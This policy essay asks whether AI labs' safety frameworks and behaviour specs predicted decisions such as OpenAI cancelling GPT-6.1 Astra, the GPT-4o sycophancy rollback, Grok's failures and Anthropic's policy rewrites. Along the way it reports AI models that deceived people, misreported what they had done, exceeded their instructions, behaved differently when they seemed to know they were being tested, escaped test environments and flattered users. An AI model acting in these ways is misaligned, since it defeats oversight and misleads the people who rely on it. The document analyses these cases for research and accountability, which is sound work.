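OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model didn't always tell people what it had or hadn't done.

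The timing was bad for OpenAI. It confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference, according to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

The framework has no threshold for deception. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception matters only indirectly. A model that followed Astra would almost certainly have been Critical in cybersecurity too, so OpenAI would have needed a convincing case that its safeguards were adequate. One argument OpenAI says it could use in such a case is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. GPT-6.1's test results would have weakened that argument, but OpenAI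 could have relied on stronger monitoring instead.

So the framework gave OpenAI a reason to hesitate, and the cancellation went beyond what it required. Jackson's account of the company's reasons, which came from its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, mentions alignment tests and no clause of the framework. If internal records showed that OpenAI's leadership had found the safeguards insufficient, the verdict would change, because the framework doesn't allow a release in that case. (A negative finding by the Safety Advisory Group alone wouldn't be enough, since leadership can reject the group's recommendations.)

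OpenAI's blog posts were more useful here than its framework. On 18 August the company wrote that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". The system card for Astra describes new alignment tests that could block a model even from internal use. Someone who read these in September would have had some reason to think OpenAI might hold back a model with bad results, but couldn't have known which results were bad enough, because OpenAI hadn't published a pass mark.

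We can't infer the pass mark from the earlier version of Astra either. OpenAI had considered that version, GPT-6 Astra, its best-aligned model and released it. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and more often than previous OpenAI models had. Jackson notes that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation.

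In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but said that outsiders need a way to determine how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, thought it peculiar that anyone would debate withholding a model that had missed its safety threshold, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair as an ethical point, but forecasting is harder for AI models because outsiders can't look up the safety threshold as they can the standard for brakes.

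Three days before the cancellation, OpenAI had also paused training for a second time, just after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Condon reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future. The framework has no rule about pausing after an incident. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it must review whether they are sufficient, but it doesn't have to pause anything to do so.

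### Two decisions by Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy required for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These included filters that checked conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was this capable, but said it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, and described the safeguards as a precaution.

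The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force gave Anthropic less choice than the word "precaution" suggests. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic complied with this rule for Opus 4. Once it had decided that it couldn't show the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to either apply ASL-3 or hold the model back for more testing.

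The clause was also fairly easy to follow. Anthropic had the safeguards ready, having loosened one of the security requirements shortly before, and could launch the model to the general public. This matches the pattern in the disputed releases.

The policy was a good forecast because of how it treated doubt. If OpenAI's framework had included the same provision, the announcement of 7 August 2026 would have triggered an immediate halt, and OpenAI could not have defended itself by distinguishing between suspecting that a model is Critical and confirming it.

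Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company declined to release the model to the public and gave access only to approved organisations. The model can find serious software vulnerabilities but could also exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). Anthropic's policy at the time, rewritten in February 2026, had capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its decision did not stem from the policy.

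About two months after its February policy rewrite, Anthropic kept its most capable model off the market. The rewrite had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, so someone who had followed the policy changes might have expected less restraint. In June Anthropic released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

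| Decision | What the framework required | Compared with the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 if Anthropic couldn't rule out the threshold | Required |
| Claude Mythos Preview for approved organisations only | Nothing specific to cyberattacks | Beyond it |
| OpenAI's training pause in July | A review of failing safeguards | Beyond it |
| Partial pause on Astra in August | A halt, if the model was Critical | Weaker |
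| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | Adequate safeguards, which OpenAI could choose | Required, though not in this form |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | A review of failing safeguards | Beyond it |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Adequate safeguards, with no limit on deception | Beyond it |

More than half of these decisions were more cautious than the lab's policy required, but the list over-represents such cases. Companies have a strong incentive to announce extra caution and much less incentive to disclose that they considered a pause and decided against it, or that they stopped short of declaring a model Critical.

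Labs also held models back before they had frameworks. Kobie points out that OpenAI withheld one of its early GPT models in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous, and the company didn't publish its first framework until 2023. A baseline forecast made without consulting safety documents should therefore already include some restraint.

### Why did the labs hold back?

At least four things could explain OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026: the framework itself, the damage from the incidents, government attention, and product quality.

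The strongest sign that the framework mattered is that OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than its other models. OpenAI required monitoring of training and evaluations that used tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. The summer's bad news was the same for all these models, so it can't explain the stricter treatment, but the Critical threshold probably can. However, OpenAI might have been more careful with its most capable model even without a rule.

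The incidents explain the timing better. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came soon after it disclosed what its agents had done, and neither depended on a new finding about a threshold. Constantin counted at least three times within three weeks that OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped their test environments. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems, so the incident clearly played a large part in the pause. Forlini reports that the company had told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

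An incident can lead a lab to hold back for reasons other than reputation. The break-in embarrassed OpenAI, but it was also good evidence that the company couldn't contain its agents, and a lab that didn't care about publicity might have stopped training for that reason alone.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. That same week, the administration had briefed companies on a process for evaluating models before release. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, reported that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. By late September, the White House opposed slowing down, at least in public. President Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes", but OpenAI still paused its training that week, possibly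 because it was more worried about Congress.

Product quality is a much more plausible explanation for GPT-6.1 than for the August pause. OpenAI described Astra as an excellent product, but customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult, which concerns usefulness as much as safety. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but doubted that it was one, partly because investors had been responding badly to talk of unsafe models.

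On this evidence, the incidents were probably the main reason OpenAI paused, and the framework influenced which model the company treated most strictly. For GPT-6.1, it's hard to tell whether the reason was safety or product quality, and OpenAI may have treated the two as the same consideration.

Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations lead to different predictions. The most informative case would be a lab rating a model Critical when there had been no recent incident and no bill was before Congress. If the lab still halted, we could attribute the halt mostly to the rule. No such case exists yet. The earlier threshold findings for Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex came at calmer times and led to safeguards rather than pauses, but the rules for those levels didn't call for a halt.

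OpenAI's response can also be compared with those of other labs. MacRumors reports that Anthropic found Claude had done something similar to the Hugging Face break-in, and that Meta had disclosed a hack by one of its models. Anthropic no longer had a firm general commitment to pause. If Anthropic and Meta slowed their training about as much as OpenAI did, OpenAI's halting clause made little difference. If only OpenAI slowed down, the clause looks more important, although OpenAI also had the worst incident, which could also explain the slowdown.

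The useful evidence about GPT-6.1 is inside OpenAI. If test users preferred the model to GPT-6 Astra and the company cancelled it anyway, that would count heavily against the product explanation. The date and content of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would show whether the framework's procedure led to the decision or only recorded it.

The Astra pause also tests the rule of thumb from the disputed releases, that labs follow their rules when the safeguards are ready and find a way around the rules otherwise. OpenAI didn't have the security it needed in early August, but it announced the problem and paused work instead of delaying the finding, which counts against the rule of thumb. However, the company read the halting clause in a way that let some training continue, and it confirmed the Critical rating only when it was ready to release the model. The estimated chance that a lab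 follows its rules without ready safeguards should probably rise a little, and more for a lab that has just had a serious public failure.

### Models that the public can't use

A lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it. While OpenAI prepared Astra for release, its staff could use Astra models as coding agents. This access followed tests that could block internal use and an initial period of restricted access. OpenAI used what it learned from its staff's use to design the safeguards for customers. Jackson reports that the company also plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled GPT-6.1.

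A lab's internal use of a model can harm outsiders. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a "more capable pre-release model" that no customer had used. The break-in would still have happened if OpenAI had decided never to sell that model.

OpenAI's framework covers some of this risk because its safeguards for Critical models, and some of those for High ones, also apply inside the company. Jain made the same point more generally about GPT-6.1, telling reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

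Withholding a model is also less of a sacrifice if the company can still use it internally. The company loses sales, but it may keep the model's help with writing code and running experiments, which is very valuable to a company whose main business is building the next model. Commercial interest alone therefore makes a cancelled release more likely than it first appears, and a halt in training or internal use is the harder test of a framework.

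Outsiders can see releases but usually not internal use, so a forecast that covers only releases can be correct and still mislead. Someone who predicted in August that OpenAI would keep Astra from the public until its safeguards improved was correct. To test the rule about halting development, they would also have needed to predict which training runs would stop and who inside the company could keep using the model. OpenAI partly answered both questions, but only in posts it chose to publish.

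## Do behaviour specifications predict what a lab does when its model misbehaves?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra largely over deception, which its Preparedness Framework doesn't treat as a risk category. Its Model Spec does cover honesty, along with flattery, political bias and many other problems that can arise in ordinary conversation. Researchers have measured whether OpenAI's models follow the Spec, but for forecasting the lab's behaviour, it matters more what the company does when they don't.

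In the best-documented case, flattery, the Spec was a good guide to what OpenAI would treat as a fault, but it predicted poorly whether the company would catch the fault before release. xAI had published much less, and its responses to Grok's failures seem to have depended more on how easy the fix was and who was complaining.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it faced a scandal over it. When the company expanded the Model Spec to 63 pages in February 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that it wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users or agree with them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition in force that April, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under it, a model asked for a critique should give constructive feedback and not act as "a sponge that doles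 out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a model that praises it without mentioning the error breaks the rule.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

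The flattery came from the training. OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

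OpenAI had some warning. Some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But the automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet its launch process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, and the tests for hallucination and deception were used mainly to track progress. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it chose to launch the update.

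The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account followed on 2 May.

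### What the rule did and didn't predict

Someone who read the Spec on 23 April would have had no reason to expect this release. OpenAI had also written in the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so nobody should have taken the rule as a guarantee. The more serious problem for a forecaster was that OpenAI hadn't turned the rule into a launch test, and outsiders couldn't have known that.

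The Spec predicted the rollback better. Commercial interest alone didn't clearly favour one, since users in the trial had liked the update. But once people began to complain, a reader of the Spec could tell how OpenAI would classify the complaint. A company with no rule on flattery could have defended the new personality as a design choice and pointed unhappy users to the settings menu. OpenAI would have found that awkward, and it referred to the Spec in both of its explanations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that one purpose of the Spec is to provide a public target that helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

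The rollback is only limited evidence that the Spec predicts OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI had never promised to withdraw a model that broke the Spec, so a reader would have had to infer the rollback. Public ridicule might have been enough to cause it without any rule. OpenAI also had the previous version of GPT-4o ready to put back, which made the rule easy to enforce. In the disputed releases, too, labs tended to follow their rules when they already had what the rules required. If OpenAI had needed a month of retraining to fix the model, the rule against flattery would have done little to predict whether the company would switch the model off in the meantime.

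### New rules for launches

After the rollback, OpenAI made promises about its own conduct, which are more useful to a forecaster than rules for the model. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when trials with users looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

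The first of these promises would have reversed the April decision, or at least made it much harder to defend. It also gave readers some basis for predicting the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra almost 17 months later.

But OpenAI didn't say how much flattery would be too much, and users have continued to see some. On 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-6 in Chat to make it more concise and reduce "overly flattering language". The update went to signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro customers, who pay more. Perhaps that model already flattered people less. Either way, a reader of the Spec could have predicted that OpenAI would reduce flattery, but not which users would get the update.

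### When users wanted the old model back

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI faced a user protest that the Spec did not cover. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users were upset, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth and had come to treat it as a companion. Within about a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and by the following week it was back in their menus.

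The Spec did not cover removing a model because it describes how models should behave, not which ones OpenAI should sell. OpenAI's May post on sycophancy would have helped slightly. In it, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that many now depended on it. A reader might have guessed from this that removing a familiar model would hurt users, but the post gave no indication that OpenAI would overlook the point in August and then give in so quickly.

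In a sense, the decision also went against the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) later found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Instant on 82%. So customer demand led OpenAI to bring back a model that followed its rules less well. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, since OpenAI had changed some of the rules after training it.

Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI announced the next one on 29 January 2026 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, while keeping it available to developers. Later that year, it gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice before retiring o3. Altman's promise can't be tested as worded, but most people who relied on it would probably have expected more than two weeks for the model whose earlier removal had caused the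 protest.

### Grok's failures and xAI's fixes

Chan writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic have published behaviour specifications. xAI's nearest equivalents are Grok's system prompts and the company's policies on risk and acceptable use.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had evaded its normal review. It responded within two days by dealing with the change, starting to publish Grok's prompts, and promising that employees would no longer be able to alter them without review. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team.

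The published prompt then contained a hint of the next failure. On 6 July xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok praised Hitler in a series of antisemitic posts. xAI started deleting the posts and removed the line the same day. On 12 July it apologised but blamed a different set of instructions, which an update had brought back into use for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

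Someone who checked the published prompt on 7 July could have predicted ruder replies, but hardly the ones that followed. If xAI's explanation is right, a change the public had not seen caused the damage. A published prompt is of limited use to forecasters when the model can also receive instructions by another route.

Chan attributes the July episode to an unauthorised prompt change, a term xAI had used for the May incident. His main point holds for both incidents. The risk framework xAI published on 20 August, six weeks after the antisemitic posts, set a limit on dishonesty but described no measures to prevent unauthorised prompt changes, although xAI had promised such measures in May. Readers of the framework couldn't tell whether xAI had introduced the measures without mentioning them or had never introduced them.

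In early January 2026, users of X used Grok to undress or sexualise women, and in some cases children, in photographs. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The policy is addressed to users, and in that respect it was quite a good predictor of the company's first response, which was also aimed at users. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

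Changes to the product came more slowly. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, after authorities in India, Britain and the European Union had demanded answers or action. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on the platform to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

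So xAI fixed the prompt failures almost at once, before any regulator could have made it do so, and restricted the image tool for everyone only after several governments had acted. Public outcry was growing over the same two weeks, so it is hard to say how much the governments contributed. But the fixes also differed in how much they burdened the company. An engineer can delete a line from a prompt in minutes and few customers will miss it, whereas banning certain image edits takes away something many users evidently wanted. A forecaster who ignored xAI's documents and considered only how much each fix would burden the company would have predicted its response to all three incidents fairly well.

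OpenAI has gone further than xAI in writing down what it won't do with a prompt. By March 2026, OpenAI had committed in its Model Spec never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. If ChatGPT began to push a political line as Grok did in May 2025, readers would know that OpenAI had ruled this out in advance. It is harder to verify that OpenAI is keeping the commitment. Chan suggests that labs could eventually use signatures from the hardware that runs a model to let outsiders confirm that the prompt in use matches the published one.

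### Does the text lead the product or follow it?

In its account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI says it usually aims to keep the document zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. If it consistently managed this, readers could use every new clause to predict how the models would behave within about three months.

The rule against flattery clearly came before the rollback, which brought the product closer to following it. But it would have been optimistic to expect compliance within three months. GPT-4o's flattery was at its worst two months after OpenAI published the expanded Spec, and OpenAI was still reducing GPT-6's compliments about 20 months after publication.

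OpenAI seems to have changed how its models handle risky requests before it updated its specification. In the April 2025 edition of the Model Spec, it wrote that some categories of instruction "require refusal or extra caution". When it launched GPT-5 in August, it described in the system card a move from hard refusals to safe completion, in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. OpenAI changed the phrase to "refusal or safe completion" in the edition of 27 October 2025. The April text was therefore an out-of-date basis for predicting how ChatGPT would handle a risky question that autumn.

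OpenAI has also removed rules that its newer models no longer needed. It used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but by March 2026 it reported that newer models learned to do this in training. In August, OpenAI recorded in its *Model Release Notes* that it had deleted outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning.

OpenAI says in the March 2026 post that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. This is the post's most important admission for forecasting, because a reader who correctly predicts that OpenAI will respond to a mismatch still has to predict which of the two it will change. Chan worries that a developer might answer public criticism by revising only the document. OpenAI would presumably reply that it publishes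 its revisions, so critics can see when it has done this.

When a model departs from its specification, OpenAI seems to change the model if the public agrees with the specification, as it did over flattery. If OpenAI prefers the model's current behaviour, as with refusals, it seems to change the specification instead. This is a guess from a handful of cases, most of them chosen because they attracted attention.

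A revision can also make a specification less useful to forecasters. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and care, retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and added advice on using judgement in unfamiliar situations. These changes may well suit more capable models, but an outsider can check whether a model showed its working much more easily than whether it showed care. Chan had warned that pressure to show adherence could push developers towards vaguer specifications, though nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that this was the motive.

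### Where the text leaves both model and lab unpredictable

Models break their developers' rules often enough that a lab can't respond to every violation. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, wrote 20 test prompts for each of 118 rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They then had each company's own models judge whether their answers followed the company's rules. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. (The Google figure means least, because the rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan doubts that they still apply to Google's products.)

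OpenAI's later models score higher. Guo and Wolfe, who work at the company, used 596 prompts and measured 89% compliance for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are simple and don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even a very low failure rate would still produce many violations. If each user had one conversation a week and the model broke a rule in 1% of them, there would be 5 million violations a week. OpenAI withdrew one update that spring. The Spec ranks rules by which instructions can override them, not by how serious a violation must be before OpenAI acts.

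Some rules are also so badly worded that a model can break them by doing the right thing. One clause in the Spec required models facing a dangerous situation to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges marked several models non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. If a newspaper reported this violation, OpenAI would almost certainly keep the model as it is and rewrite the clause. A forecaster who took the clause literally would wrongly expect OpenAI to change the model.

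Contradictions cause a similar problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Spec. All five broke it on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they mostly behaved alike. When five models respond differently and all break the Spec, the most likely cause is the text, and the researchers did find conflicting principles in such cases. For instance, when someone who might be a researcher asks a risky question, answering can violate a safety rule and refusing can violate the rule to assume good intentions.

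Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and the judges were AI models, but the judges' disagreements are also informative. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses as problematic and OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%, though both had the same text. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three judges scored 0.42. In one case, a model had declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a principle that allowed the refusal, and Claude 4 Sonnet cited another that forbade it. If the user had complained, OpenAI could have quoted the Spec to support either the user or the model.

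OpenAI has revised the document several times since, but some contradictions remain. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, broke the August 2026 edition into 405 rules and had Claude Opus 5 search for pairs that no response could satisfy together. The model flagged 13 pairs, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one of the five, a user describes conduct that puts her child at risk and asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mother. One rule allows polite reassurance, but another forbids flattery.

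OpenAI's developers responded positively to the findings. This conflict may also be more settled than it looks. In the April 2025 edition, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and OpenAI marks the comforting answer as a violation. The example suggests that OpenAI would also reject reassurance in the mother's case. However, the company released its most flattering model only two weeks after publishing that edition.

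More examples in the Spec would clarify what the model should do, but readers still wouldn't know what OpenAI will do when the model fails. Chan proposes that labs name the measurements they track after release and the decisions, such as a rollback, that those measurements could trigger. For example, OpenAI could set a maximum rate of flattery on a published test and commit to restoring the previous version within a week if an update exceeded it. Behaviour specifications would then have the same if-then structure as frontier safety frameworks, and outsiders could check whether the company kept its commitment.

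## What happens to a commitment when keeping it becomes costly?

A lab that expects to break a rule can change the rule first. Even a rollback trigger like the one Chan proposes would help outsiders little if the company could raise the permitted rate of flattery just before an update exceeded it. Firms with climate targets for 2020 did something similar, letting nearly four disappear for every one they openly missed. Changes to AI safety frameworks are easier to trace, because labs date each version and usually list the changes. Anthropic has the longest record, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026.

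### The duty to pause and its footnote

In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed the safeguards each level required. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. The exception for competitors' behavior was very narrow. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

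In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider. It could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did lower them, it would also make the case for regulation to the US government. The exception was in a footnote, but it made every commitment in the policy depend in principle on what rivals did.

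The same revision loosened other rules. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic records in its changelog that it turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing because it had decided that the ability didn't require stricter safeguards at the level it had first considered. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its current models and the danger point, because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure.

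But Anthropic's revision tightened at least one rule. Anthropic could previously rely on preset tests, but now it had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Seven months later, this rule led it to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, so a revision can also produce a binding commitment.

### Two changes just before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew the commitment on 31 March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds don't come in neat levels and that the rule added needless complexity. Less than two months later it released Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Under the old rule, it would have needed to define tests for ASL-4 by then. The March revision did add two thresholds above ASL-3, but it left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards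 for later.

The next revision took effect on 14 May, about a week before the launch. It changed one footnote, on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covered. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to protect against a skilled employee who tried to steal the model's weights, or an employee working for a foreign government.

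Anthropic argued that the main danger from a model at this level was large numbers of people using it without its safeguards. It said attackers were more likely to achieve this with a universal jailbreak than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. The argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, the group the threshold concerned, but it was just as true in October 2024, when Anthropic last rewrote the standard. The timing suggests that the company compared the standard with the security it had built and changed the standard where the two didn't match. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this and calls the change a minor revision.

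The timing probably isn't a coincidence. Anthropic revised the policy eight times in 1,023 days. If it had picked the dates at random, the chance of a revision in the eight days before a given launch would be about 6%. This revision changed only the rule that was about to apply.

A forecaster who had read the March text and predicted ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 would have been right, except about one of the threats those safeguards covered.

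### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

The May 2025 policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had based this decision mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, because most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy to remove the lower threshold, keep only the higher one, and drop the promise of an affirmative case. The practical loss may have been small at first, since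 Anthropic had just published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that covered similar topics.

The change at the higher threshold was larger. The table compares what Anthropic required of itself in 2025 with the version now in force.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What crosses the threshold | A model that could dramatically accelerate AI scaling | AI progress at double its earlier pace, with automation a large part of the cause and further acceleration likely |
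| Security | At minimum, protection against theft by state-level attackers | Ambitious security research, with state-level protection a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Argument for safety | An affirmative case, according to the company's expectation at the time | A risk report, with outside review |
| If safeguards aren't ready | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm | Delay in certain scenarios that depend on rivals |

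GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it was already using. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, and to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival had introduced at a similar cost. The rewrite weakened only Anthropic's promises about more capable future models.

In return, Anthropic offered more information. Besides the roadmap of safety goals, it would publish regular risk reports on its models, including models that only its staff could use. It also promised outside review of a risk report, but only if the report covered a model above the automated-research threshold and left out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

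The rewrite also made one later decision harder to predict. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to keep under assessment and said it would consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber skills. It deleted this passage in February, then in April gave Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations because of the model's cyber abilities.

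### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic described the political climate as "anti-regulatory". Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

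Competition was part of Anthropic's argument for easing its safety restrictions. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive asks why the company should make unilateral commitments if competitors are "blazing ahead". Gallagher identifies him as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist.

GovAI defends Anthropic's decision to drop the rule by comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the rule, paused, and fallen behind. It could also have kept the rule and used the exception in the footnote, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. GovAI thinks dropping the rule and explaining why was better than either. Its researchers were less worried about losing the pause than about some other effects of the change, partly because they had never thought Anthropic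 was likely to pause.

Critics thought this let Anthropic off too easily. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by labs worthless. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Some of the anger was about what Anthropic's staff had told people privately. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A commenter replied that in almost every conversation they had had about the policy, Anthropic employees had described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent over time. Another reader disputed that exception, citing the title of Karnofsky's 2024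 paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

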